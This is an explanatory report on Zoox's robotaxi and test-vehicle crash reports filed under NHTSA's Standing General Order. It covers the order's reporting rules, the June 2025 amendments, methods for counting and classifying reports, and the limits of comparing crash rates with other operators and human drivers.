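# Zoox's crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order

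## What the order makes Zoox report, and when

Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi company. It runs two kinds of vehicle on US roads. The test vehicle is a Toyota Highlander with Zoox's driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The robotaxi is an electric vehicle of Zoox's own design, with no steering wheel or pedals and two facing rows of seats for four passengers. Zoox charges fares in Las Vegas and carries early riders in San Francisco, and its robotaxis also drive in Austin and Miami, as Hall reported in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (2026). The robotaxi reached Santa Monica in November 2026. It reached Atlanta the same month, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* (2026). In both cities, only employees and their families and friends can ride for now.

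The Las Vegas fares depend on a federal exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, enforces vehicle standards written for human drivers. In July 2026 it exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight of these standards, including those for brakes and rear visibility, according to its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis in each of the next two years, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). It had 105 at the time. Zoox also needs state and local approval to charge fares, and NHTSA attached extra reporting requirements to the exemption.

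By then, Zoox had been required to report crashes for five years. On June 29, 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 ("the order"), which requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation. Zoox was on the first list of companies and is on the current one. The order has lighter rules for Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human stays responsible. The stricter rules are for an automated driving system (ADS), which does all of the driving within set conditions (Levels 3 to 5). Zoox's system is an ADS, even in a prototype with a safety operator on board, so the stricter rules cover the Highlanders as well as the robotaxis.

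### Why NHTSA issued the order

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its 2026 case to the White House budget office for renewing the order, explains why the agency's older "early warning" rules were a poor way to learn about crashes of automated vehicles. Manufacturers filed reports only once a quarter, and only about deaths and injuries where somebody had already made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports didn't identify vehicles with an ADS, and companies that operated such vehicles but didn't make them didn't have to report at all. Companies can also change this kind of software over the air, so a quarterly report may describe a system that no longer exists. One day before it issued the order, NHTSA asked the same office for emergency processing in its *Emergency Clearance Request* (2021).

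NHTSA issued the order under the Safety Act, the federal statute on vehicle defects and recalls. Section 30166(g) of Title 49 lets NHTSA require any person to "file reports or answers to specific questions", and the statute's definition of motor vehicle equipment covers ADS. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on the Act's preventive purpose, which is that the agency should find defects before they injure people. The reports are meant to point investigators to possible defects. NHTSA did not design them as accident statistics and does not ask for the mileage that statistics would need.

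A company that files late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty, and NHTSA can refer it to the Justice Department. The maximum penalty was $22,992 per violation per day in 2021. It is now $27,874, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations.

### From the crash to the filing

A minor crash near Las Vegas in June 2025 illustrates the procedure. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-11166* is a third-party copy of the record that Zoox filed. A 2019 Highlander was driving itself toward an intersection when the light turned yellow. The operator switched the system off and braked to a stop, and a pickup truck hit the Highlander from behind. Both vehicles had minor damage. Nobody reported an injury or notified the police. The operator did not feel comfortable driving the Highlander back, so it was towed.

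Zoox's duty to report a crash begins when it has notice of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, defines notice broadly. Information from any source counts, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if Zoox hasn't verified the facts. The one exception is a crash that Zoox knows of only from another company's report under the order, if Zoox has nothing material to add. In the Las Vegas crash, the operator was in the car, so Zoox presumably had notice immediately.

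The order also defines "crash" broadly, as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A Zoox vehicle can be involved without touching anything. If it brakes oddly and two other cars collide, it is involved once someone alleges that the braking contributed. The crash must happen on a publicly accessible road, which excludes closed test tracks.

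A crash is reportable only if the ADS was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. In Las Vegas a human had control when the truck hit, but Zoox still had to report the crash because its system had been driving shortly before. Zoox gave no figure for the gap between takeover and impact, though it was presumably under 30 seconds. Without this window, the data would omit every crash in which an operator took over at the last moment, including some that an investigator would most want to see. The current text also counts failed attempts to switch the system on during the window.

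The rule can mislead people who use the data. In this report, Zoox entered "Verified Not Engaged" in the engagement field, which apparently describes the moment of impact, but the narrative (the company's free-text account) begins with the vehicle in autonomous mode. Anyone who filters for engaged vehicles using that field alone will miss this crash.

Severity then decides the deadline. Zoox must report within five calendar days of notice if the crash involved any of the following:

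- a death
- the transport of anyone to a hospital for treatment
- a strike of a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a car, such as a pedestrian, cyclist, scooter rider or motorcyclist
- an air bag deployment
- a tow-away

The air bag and tow-away triggers cover every vehicle in the crash, and the injury trigger covers everyone involved. Zoox filed the Las Vegas crash as a five-day report, despite the minor damage, because it met the tow-away trigger and no other. A five-day report therefore does not always mean a serious crash.

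If none of the five triggers applies, Zoox must report only crashes that cause property damage, and its report is due by the 15th of the month after the month in which it received notice. Damage qualifies if Zoox can reasonably expect it to exceed $1,000. Damage of $1,000 or less qualifies only if the Zoox vehicle was the only vehicle in the crash, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. Zoox must therefore report a robotaxi scraping a bollard even if the damage is slight, but not a car tapping a stationary robotaxi and causing $600 of damage. If the Las Vegas operator had driven the Highlander home, the current text would have required a report only if the damage exceeded $1,000, because the truck hit the Highlander.

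Zoox may also not have to report a crash that injures someone. If a car bumps a robotaxi, the damage is under $1,000, and a passenger has a sore neck but does not go to the hospital, the text of the order does not require Zoox to report the crash.

After filing a five-day report, Zoox must update it if it receives materially new information on any of nine fields, including engagement, injury severity, damage and the narrative. The new version is due by the 15th of the following month. Zoox does not have to seek out new information, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's public guide to the data. It has no duty to update monthly reports, so a low damage estimate or a sketchy first account in one may never be corrected.

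NHTSA publishes the reports about once a month as spreadsheet files. The release log in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) shows a delay of about a month. For example, the files released on June 16, 2025 included reports received through May 15. With that delay, a minor crash on April 1 can take eleven weeks to become public, because Zoox has until mid-May to report it and the release that includes it comes in mid-June.

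### What changed in June 2025

NHTSA has amended the order three times, effective August 2021, May 2023 and June 16, 2025. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the third amendment kept the order's basic structure but made several of the obligations much lighter.

| | Original rules (June 2021) | Rules since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
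| Deadline, crash with a severity trigger | One day after notice, with an update on the tenth day | Five days after notice |
| Deadline, other ADS crashes | 15th of the following month | 15th of the following month |
| Damage threshold for those other crashes | None | Over $1,000, unless the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |
| Duplicate reports of one crash | Each company with a duty to report files | One company files, unless another has materially different information |
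| Month with nothing new | Company files a report to confirm it | No filing |

The 2023 version already gave companies five days to report a crash whose only triggers were a tow-away or an air bag, so the Las Vegas crash would have had the same deadline before or after June 16. For hospital cases, deaths and crashes involving vulnerable road users, the deadline increased from one day to five. NHTSA defended the change by saying that companies had to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a noteworthy crash.

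A less visible change concerns vulnerable road users. Under the 2021 text, Zoox had to report a crash within a day if such a person had allegedly contributed to it. This covered a crash in which a cyclist swerved, the Zoox vehicle braked and a van hit it from behind. Now the cyclist's involvement counts only if a vehicle in the crash strikes the cyclist. Otherwise the same crash goes in a monthly report, or needs no report if the damage is small.

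These changes lower the number of filings even if Zoox's vehicles drive and crash as before. A crash with a severity trigger used to produce at least two versions of a report, and now it often produces one. The empty monthly reports are gone. Duplicate reports matter less for Zoox than for most companies because it designs, builds and operates the robotaxi itself, as Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) describes. But Toyota built the test vehicles and is also on NHTSA's list, so under a literal reading of the old rules, one Highlander crash could have required two reports if Toyota had heard of it.

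The damage threshold is the change that removes crashes from the record. It drops small collisions in which someone else hit the Zoox vehicle but keeps those in which the Zoox vehicle was the striking vehicle. The share of reports with Zoox as the striking vehicle should therefore rise after June 2025 even if the system drives the same way.

NHTSA's estimates don't show how large the overall drop in reported crashes is. The agency expects about 5,425 first reports of ADS crashes a year from 67 companies, including 2,810 five-day reports, and 112 updates. It estimates that the whole order will require 19,208 hours of paperwork a year, down from 31,319. (A later passage in the same document gives the cut as 30,220.5 hours, which does not fit those two figures.) The hours fell partly because NHTSA shortened the form and revised its own estimates, so the decrease doesn't measure the drop in reported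 crashes.

### What a published report contains

Each report has its own Report ID, and Zoox's begin with 30610. An update keeps the ID and gets a new version number. NHTSA adds two further codes, one that links reports about the same incident and one that links incidents involving the same vehicle. The company fills in nearly everything else:

- **Vehicle:** make, model, model year, vehicle identification number (NHTSA withholds the last six characters), and whether an operator was in the vehicle, remote or absent
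- **Setting:** month and time, city, type of road, surface and weather
- **Crash:** what the vehicle collided with, its speed and movement beforehand, air bags, towing and the highest injury severity that anyone alleged
- **Follow-up:** whether the police or another agency investigated
- **Narrative:** the company's own account of events before, during and after the crash

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for), and the narrative. The company ticks a box for each field and sends the agency's lawyers a separate request with its reasons. In the narrative, it must also bracket the exact words it wants to hide. NHTSA then withholds the material until its chief counsel decides, so a redaction in the public file does not mean the agency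 has accepted the claim. The narrative is the most serious loss of the three, and companies' redactions of it are now disputed.

In report 30610-11166, all three fields are public. Zoox gave the software version as 287.25.06.13, answered "Yes" on the design domain and left its narrative readable, except for street names, which the public copy replaces with XXX. The narrative is still only Zoox's account. NHTSA publishes what companies submit without checking it first, and police were not at the scene, so there is no officer's report to compare with Zoox's description of the yellow light.

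## Counting Zoox's reports and sorting them by kind

NHTSA's data files have a row for every version of every report, so they contain more Zoox rows than Zoox crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 separate incidents, which means about 42% of the records were repeats.

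### The counting procedure

A count of Zoox's crashes takes four steps, and the order matters.

1. Join the archive file to the current file. NHTSA divides the data at June 16, 2025, so anyone who downloads only the current file misses Zoox's first four years of reports. The division follows the date of filing, which means that a crash from early June 2025 can turn up in the current file. The two files have different fields and injury categories, which need matching first. NHTSA also keeps a separate "Other" file for reports that don't identify the type of automation, and a complete search includes it. Old downloads are risky. NHTSA's change log records that a system fault kept Zoox's report 30610-4815 out of the March 2023 release. The report appeared a month later.

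2. Keep only the latest version of each Report ID. Otherwise one crash counts twice or more, especially under the old rules, which required an update on the tenth day. This step comes after the join because Zoox may have updated an old report after June 16, 2025, in which case the versions would be in different files. The archive's report types also include "No New or Updated Incident Reports", the old monthly confirmation that nothing had happened. Those rows describe no crash and should go.

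3. Merge reports that share a Same Incident ID. This prevents a double count when a second company, such as Toyota, reports the same Highlander crash. To find such reports, search for Zoox as the operating company as well as the reporting company. The ID itself is fallible. NHTSA generates it from the contents of the report, and a missing or incorrect vehicle identification number can make it wrong, absent or different between two versions of one report. Teoh and colleagues add that it doesn't work at the level of the crash when two automated vehicles hit each other, as happened twice in 2023 with vehicles from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. It is worth comparing the month, time, city and narrative before accepting or rejecting a match.

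4. Separate the test vehicles from the robotaxis by make and model. The test vehicles appear as Toyota Highlanders and the robotaxis as Zoox. Without this step, crashes of cars with a human operator count toward the record of a vehicle that has none. The Highlanders are numerous enough to matter. A December 2025 recall by Zoox covered 332 vehicles of both kinds, while a July 2026 recall by Zoox covered 105 robotaxis alone. If Zoox had no more robotaxis in December than in July, at least two-thirds of the 332 were test vehicles.

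### The published counts

Two published totals cover different parts of this record. Teoh and colleagues kept 53 Zoox crashes. Washington, a journalist at the car site Torque News, reported 32 in spring 2026, which appears to be the latest published total.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | June 16, 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Repeat filings | Removed | No stated rule |
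| Exclusions | Not on a public road, not a real crash, or system not engaged in the time leading up to the crash | None stated |
| Zoox total | 53 | 32 |

Teoh and colleagues also read the narratives to decide whether each crash was police-reportable, meaning serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of sensor damage, since a slight knock can break an expensive sensor. Of Zoox's 53 crashes over three and a half years, they judged 5 police-reportable, 5 possibly so and 43 not. These judgments are subjective and depend on narratives that Zoox wrote.

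Zoox reported more incidents than the 53 left after exclusions. Teoh and colleagues don't give the original total, but they excluded about a quarter of incidents across all companies. If they excluded the same share of Zoox's incidents, the company reported about 70. The true figure could be higher, because operators often drive test vehicles manually and the study excluded most crashes in manual mode.

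The count of 53 also provides almost no information about the robotaxi. In the study's sample, every crash with no operator involved a Waymo vehicle, and every crash with only a remote operator involved a Cruise vehicle. Zoox's crashes must have had an operator in the vehicle, except for any among the five crashes in the whole sample with an unknown operator type.

Washington's count of 32 is less certain. He did not explain how he treated updates or duplicates, so the number of separate incidents may be lower. He also gave a total of 825 incidents "across four companies", but his figures for the four (697 for Waymo, 41 for Avride, 32 for Zoox and 18 for Tesla) add up to 788. The other 37 may belong to companies he didn't name.

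Adding 53 and 32 does not give a total for Zoox's crashes. Neither figure covers crashes that Zoox reported between January and mid-June 2025, and the first leaves out crashes that the second would include. In Miami in November 2025, for example, a Zoox operator took over, began to cross an intersection and collided with a motorcycle. Teoh and colleagues would probably have excluded that crash, since they counted crashes after a takeover only when the operator was trying to avoid an imminent crash. The damage threshold also changed in June 2025, so the later file would omit some minor crashes that count toward the 53.

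The count of 32 is now out of date as well. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a list of copied federal records, includes two Zoox crashes from June 2026 and one from July. Filings for other companies reach at least September, including the one for the Atlanta collision in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Getting a current total therefore requires running the four steps on NHTSA's newest release. Platform Aeronaut's list helps with finding a report but can't supply the total, because it includes a report only if the first 11 characters of the vehicle identification number match a vehicle on the site's rosters.

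### What kinds of crash Zoox reports

Teoh and colleagues break crashes down by type, injury, city and speed for all companies together, and give some separate figures for Waymo and Cruise but none for Zoox. Wiacek's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026), an NHTSA analysis of reports from July 2021 to June 2025, doesn't separate the companies at all. Among crashes of light vehicles with a safety driver on board and the system engaged at impact, Wiacek found that 57% were rear-end collisions (156 of 272), and in all 156 another vehicle hit the automated one. With no safety driver, the share was 25%. Because Zoox's fleet has many test vehicles, rear-end crashes may make up more of its record than of a driverless fleet's, but this inference rests on data that include other companies' vehicles.

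For Zoox itself, we have to rely on the individual reports. The examples below show the range of crashes and some problems with sorting them. They are not a representative sample, so their proportions don't show how common each kind of crash is.

NHTSA's *Report 30610-15722* (2026) describes a crash in Austin. A robotaxi carrying a passenger stopped for a pedestrian with a leashed dog, and the car behind hit it. The passenger felt "dazed" and "kind of woozy" and asked for emergency services. The robotaxi started to leave, but its fender made a noise, so it pulled over and a tow truck took it away.

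In Seattle, a Highlander was waiting at a stop sign when an e-scooter rider passed it, made a U-turn and rode into its rear bumper. Zoox described the act as "visibly deliberate" in NHTSA's *Report 30610-6592* (2023). The bumper had minor scratches, and the rider later complained of a sore foot and apparently received medical attention.

NHTSA's *Report 30610-13377* (2025) describes the Miami crash. The Highlander had stopped for cross-traffic, inched forward and stopped again before the operator took over. As the operator drove across, a motorcyclist riding at high speed hit the driver's side. The motorcyclist fell but was not taken to a hospital.

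The most violent of the four crashes was in Santa Monica in February 2026, nine months before Zoox's robotaxis reached the city. An SUV hit the right rear corner of a Highlander that was about to change lanes, according to NHTSA's *Report 30610-14167* (2026). Air bags deployed in both vehicles, and the police detained the SUV's driver. The operator and two passengers reported soreness and a headache.

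Zoox entered these crashes in the form as follows:

| | Austin | Seattle | Miami | Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Robotaxi | Test vehicle | Test vehicle | Test vehicle |
| Zoox vehicle's speed | 0 mph | 0 mph | 1 mph | 17 mph |
| Crash with | Passenger car | "Other, see Narrative" | Motorcycle | SUV |
| Highest injury | None, property damage only | Minor | Unknown | Minor, no hospitalization |
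| System engaged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report type | Five-day | Ten-day update | Monthly | Five-day |

Several of these entries would mislead anyone who sorted by them alone. The injury field for the Austin report lists no injury, although the passenger felt unwell enough to ask for help. In the archive file, "minor" means a possible injury that needed no medical treatment. That definition fits the Seattle case poorly, because the rider apparently received treatment. The current file uses different labels, such as "Minor W/O Hospitalization", so a count of minor injuries across both files combines two definitions.

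Crashes involving vulnerable road users are also hard to find by filtering. The Seattle rider is listed under "Other, see Narrative", so a search for pedestrians and cyclists would miss that crash. A search of only five-day reports would miss the Miami motorcyclist, whose crash Zoox filed as a monthly report, presumably because the motorcycle hit the Highlander rather than being hit by it. Teoh and colleagues avoided the problem by identifying road users from the narratives.

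The engagement field is unreliable in a different way. The operator had taken over before impact in both the Miami crash and the June 2025 crash near Las Vegas, but Zoox entered "Verified Engaged" for Miami and not for Las Vegas. It also entered "Verified Engaged" in NHTSA's *Report 30610-15481* (2026), where a Highlander in manual mode hit a parked car in San Francisco. The Miami and San Francisco entries make sense if the field covers the 30 seconds before a crash, as NHTSA defines it for the archive file, but the Las Vegas entry does not. Separating crashes under the system's control from those under an operator's control therefore requires reading every narrative. This is at least possible for Zoox, whose narratives Washington found detailed, whereas Tesla had withheld all 18 of its own.

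Speed here means the speed of the Zoox vehicle alone, which is a poor guide to severity. The Miami Highlander was moving at 1 mph when the motorcycle hit it. In Austin in March 2026, a Highlander was slowing and moving at 2 mph when a garbage truck hit it head-on. NHTSA's *Report 30610-14264* (2026) lists damage to the hood, headlight, driver's door and a hinge on the windshield pillar. In Las Vegas, a Highlander was approaching a red light at 3 mph when a car ran into it, and the car's front air bags deployed, according to NHTSA's *Report 30610-15638* (2026).

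City names are more reliable, but the counts for each city depend on how much Zoox drives there. A high count for San Francisco could mean more miles there or more difficult streets.

### When the Zoox vehicle had stopped

Across all companies, the automated vehicle had stopped in about 60% of the crashes with its system engaged, according to Wiacek. The other driver seems to be responsible for some of Zoox's crashes of this kind. In San Francisco in spring 2026, cars twice reversed into stopped Highlanders that had honked first. NHTSA's *Report 30610-14663* (2026) covers the first crash and NHTSA's *Report 30610-15063* (2026) covers the second.

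Rear-end crashes are harder to judge, because the way a vehicle stops can contribute to the collision. In NHTSA's *Report 30610-14152* (2026), a Highlander made a left turn in San Francisco, came to an "abrupt stop" and was hit by the car behind it. The report's main entries are almost the same as those for the Austin robotaxi: 0 mph, system engaged, a passenger car, no injury. But the Austin robotaxi stopped for a pedestrian, while Zoox doesn't mention anything in the Highlander's way in its description of the San Francisco collision. In both cases, the driver behind may have been following too closely, which would matter to an insurer. But NHTSA is looking for defects, and software that stops a car for no good reason may be defective.

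Zoox told NHTSA about two crashes in which motorcycles ran into its vehicles from behind, and later acknowledged that its software had braked unnecessarily hard. NHTSA lists the relevant reports as 30610-7578, 30610-7589 and 30610-4810, so readers can compare the original narratives with that acknowledgment.

It is more useful to sort these crashes by the reason for the stop, such as a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the narrative gives no reason, the crash belongs in an undecided group. Crashes involving moving vehicles call for the same caution. In the Santa Monica report, Zoox wrote in the narrative that the Highlander was "preparing to change lanes", but entered "Changing Lanes" as its movement before the crash. If the Highlander had already begun to move right, it may have entered the SUV's path. The collision damaged the Highlander's data recording systems,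 so even Zoox may have trouble establishing which entry is correct.

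## Comparing Zoox's record with other operators and with human drivers

Journalists use the reports to rank robotaxi companies, and researchers use them to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Most of these comparisons are limited because the order requires companies to report their crashes but not the miles they drive.

### Press tallies

Washington ranked Waymo first with 697 incidents, followed by Avride with 41, Zoox with 32 and Tesla with 18. He warned that the raw numbers are misleading, attributing Waymo's high count to the size of its operation and Tesla's low count to a slow rollout. Zoox's place in the ranking is likewise not evidence that it drives more safely than Avride or less safely than Tesla.

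Other outlets have published crash counts with fewer caveats. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* gives no mileage, so a reader can't tell whether 14 is a lot. In *How Many Robotaxis Are Crashing*, CleanTechnica charted each company's crashes through October 15, 2025, and noted that General Motors and Cruise had probably reported the same crashes twice. It also acknowledged that nobody could judge the figures without knowing the miles driven and the kinds of road. A count can't rank companies, but several crashes with the same cause may point to a defect however far the vehicles drove. An update to the CleanTechnica article therefore overstated the problem when it endorsed a reader's comment that such raw numbers "have no meaning whatsoever".

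### The dispute over redacted narratives

Policymakers in Washington were more interested in how the detailed crash narratives from Zoox and Waymo differed from Tesla's, all of which Tesla had withheld as confidential business information.

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that Tesla justified its secrecy by arguing that it would "suffer financial harm" because competitors could use the data to assess its progress. Washington also considered the argument that a narrative could reveal how a company's software combines sensor data or handles unusual situations. He replied that Zoox and Waymo compete in the same market and publish their narratives without apparent harm. A narrative has to describe what happened on the road but doesn't have to explain the software. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold particular words.

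The reply is a good argument against withholding whole narratives, although outsiders might not notice if Zoox's openness did help a competitor. Washington also argued that Tesla's redactions hampered NHTSA's search for defects. This is doubtful, because NHTSA receives the text it withholds from the public.

Complaints about redaction predate Tesla's robotaxis. In 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, wrote that companies' redactions seemed to go beyond confidential business information. Teoh and colleagues found some redaction in nearly all the narratives they read from 2021 to 2024, and a few narratives were missing entirely. They suggest that NHTSA prohibit complete redaction.

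Tesla has since refiled these reports with the narratives public, and Electrek counted 17 separate crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. Washington's count of 18 may include a repeat. In several crashes, another driver ran into a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote operator had taken over and drove the car into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Tesla had entered "Verified Engaged" for every crash, so nobody could have learned about the remote operators from that entry.

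Washington's contrast between Zoox and Tesla is therefore out of date for automated vehicles, though Electrek reports that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its separate reports on driver assistance. The contrast was never evidence about safety, because a company can describe its crashes well and still have too many of them. Readers can, however, use Zoox's narratives to question individual crashes, such as the abrupt stop in San Francisco.

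### The missing miles

To turn a crash count into a rate, we need to know the exposure, or amount of driving, usually in miles. Zoox gives its mileage only in round totals. In March 2026, it reported nearly 2 million robotaxi miles in a statement that CleanTechnica reprinted as *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026). By August 2026, its robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles on public roads in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to Axios. That total starts with the launch of free public rides in Las Vegas, which Fortune (2025) reported on September 10, 2025.

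These totals leave out the test vehicles. Zoox's fleet with safety drivers had covered more than 1 million miles by February 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Hall reports that test vehicles have driven in Los Angeles since spring 2025, long before the robotaxi arrived there. Zoox does not seem to have published a current mileage total for its test vehicles.

Suppose we divide Washington's 32 incidents by 3 million miles anyway. The result is 10.7 crashes per million miles. Chance affects any small count, so the figure needs an interval around it. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, the 95% interval runs from about 7.3 to 15.1. The choice of mileage matters even more:

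| Crashes | Assumed miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 million | 32.0 | 21.9 to 45.2 |
| 32 | 2 million | 16.0 | 10.9 to 22.6 |
| 32 | 3 million | 10.7 | 7.3 to 15.1 |

None of these is Zoox's actual crash rate, because the crashes and the miles come from different driving. Washington's count runs from June 2025 to spring 2026 and covers both robotaxis and test vehicles. The 3 million miles run from September 2025 into the summer of 2026 and cover only robotaxis. For example, the Miami motorcycle crash of November 2025 falls within the count's period, but the Highlander's miles are not in the total. Leaving out the test vehicles' miles makes the rate too high, while including miles the robotaxis drove after the count ended makes it too low. The 2-million-mile figure fits the end date better but still excludes the test vehicles.

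An interval for the crash rate can account for uncertainty about mileage as well as chance. If we knew only that Zoox had driven between 1 and 3 million miles, we would pair the lowest mileage with the highest plausible number of crashes, and the highest mileage with the lowest. For 32 crashes, that gives one crash per 22,000 to 137,000 miles, which is too wide to be much use. Counting only the crashes that seem to be Zoox's fault would leave the mileage just as uncertain and add a judgment that depends on Zoox's own narratives.

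A better estimate is possible for the robotaxi alone, by counting each of its crashes from September 10, 2025 to early August 2026 once and dividing the total by 3 million miles. The result would still be rough, because Zoox rounds its mileage and doesn't break it down by city. It would also include crashes too minor for most human drivers to report.

Mismatched dates can also distort a comparison with Waymo. Dividing Waymo's 697 incidents by the more than 270 million driverless miles it reports through June 2026 gives 2.6 per million, about a quarter of Zoox's 10.7. This makes Waymo's rate look too low because the miles go back years before the incidents in Washington's count. Waymo had already driven 100 million of those miles by September 2025, according to Fortune.

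NHTSA had logged 123 collisions of Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode as of March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Dividing this larger count by the 3 million miles would also be a mistake, because many of the collisions presumably happened before the period those miles cover.

Zoox has the data to calculate a proper crash rate and uses a similar figure internally. In its safety case, which CleanTechnica reprinted as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox uses simulation and real driving to predict how many miles its vehicles will drive per collision, injury and death. It compares these predictions with a human benchmark, adjusted for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use, and aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. The Next Web points out that Zoox hasn't published the result or defined "significantly".

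Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, said that 3 million miles gave the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*. That mileage may justify high confidence about minor collisions, but it can't for deaths. In the human driving data that Teoh and colleagues used, drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 0.07 fatal crashes in 3 million miles. If Zoox had none, we would learn almost nothing about how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers.

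### The IIHS comparison with human drivers

Teoh and colleagues calculated a crash rate with matching mileage, but only for Waymo's driverless vehicles. They first had to make the vehicles' crashes comparable with those of human drivers. Automated vehicle companies report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, while people fail to report around half of all crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

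The three researchers therefore judged from the narratives which crashes were police-reportable. They accepted any answer that two of them agreed on and discussed the remaining cases. They treated every crash with an air bag deployment as police-reportable. They judged 159 of the 736 crashes across all companies (about 22%) to be reportable or possibly reportable.

The human crash rate is the number of police-reported crashes in the urban areas of California, Arizona and Texas where Waymo operated, divided by federal mileage estimates. It excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the study period.

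| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. A Poisson interval for that rate runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so it is consistent with a driver much safer or much worse than the average human. A company with few miles in each city, such as Zoox, would face the same problem.

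The researchers could check their coding against police involvement, which the reports mentioned in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 16% of the rest. Their judgments therefore seem to reflect real differences in severity. The injury result needs more careful interpretation because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes used to calculate the driverless rate were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

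The study has no crash rate for Zoox because Zoox did not publish its mileage for the study period. The 3 million robotaxi miles can't be used to calculate one because the count starts after the study's data end. Waymo's result can't be used to estimate Zoox's because the companies use different software and vehicles, and the researchers warn against applying the finding to other operators.

The hypothetical Zoox rate of 10.7 crashes per million miles also isn't comparable with the human rate of 4.06, because the Zoox rate includes minor crashes and the human rate includes only crashes that police recorded. The study judged 10 of Zoox's 53 earlier crashes reportable or possibly reportable. If the same share applied to the 32 newer crashes, Zoox's rate would fall to 2.0, about half the human rate. This estimate is unreliable because the share comes from older crashes under broader reporting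 rules and the mileage is still wrong. But it shows that Zoox's rate can be above or below the human rate depending on which crashes are counted.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. For Zoox, this would separate most of the robotaxis' miles from those of the test vehicles.

### Comparing the mix of crashes

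*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated vehicles and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. The automated-vehicle data cover 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and include every company that files ADS reports. The human-driver data come from NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, which ends in 2024, so the comparison uses only 828 of the incidents. The main results use the 576 of those with no human driver on board.

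Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, classified the crashes from their narratives into the types used in the national sample. Because companies report many minor crashes, Jang applied several severity thresholds and looked for differences that held under all of them.

Two crash types made up a smaller share of crashes among the automated vehicles than among human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The turning result is less certain because the reports have no field that can directly confirm the model's choice of that category. Where Jang could check crash types against the structured fields, the model was right 74% of the time.

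Jang also found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the ratio was one to one. Excluding Waymo gave a similar result, but so few crashes remained that the uncertainty interval was very wide.

A smaller share doesn't mean a lower rate. If a fleet's share of single-vehicle crashes is half the human share, but the fleet crashes twice as often per mile, it has single-vehicle crashes as often per mile as people do. The results are also weak evidence about Zoox's robotaxi, because nearly all of Zoox's crashes through 2024 had an operator in the vehicle, so the driverless sample can contain few or none of them.

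The rear-end result resembles the Zoox reports in which drivers hit stopped Highlanders. But a vehicle that brakes abruptly will be hit from behind more often, which makes it look better on this measure. Jang acknowledges the problem and finds no sign of it in the combined data. It remains a concern for Zoox because of the hard braking before the two motorcycle crashes.

Jang warns that Waymo and Cruise filled in the operator-type field differently for driverless cars. When Jang selected only incidents marked "None" in that field during the comparison period, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. The field is therefore a poor way to find Zoox's robotaxis.

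Towing is also a poor measure of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated vehicle was usually stationary when the other driver hit it, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Companies tow automated vehicles that can't resume driving themselves, even after a minor collision.

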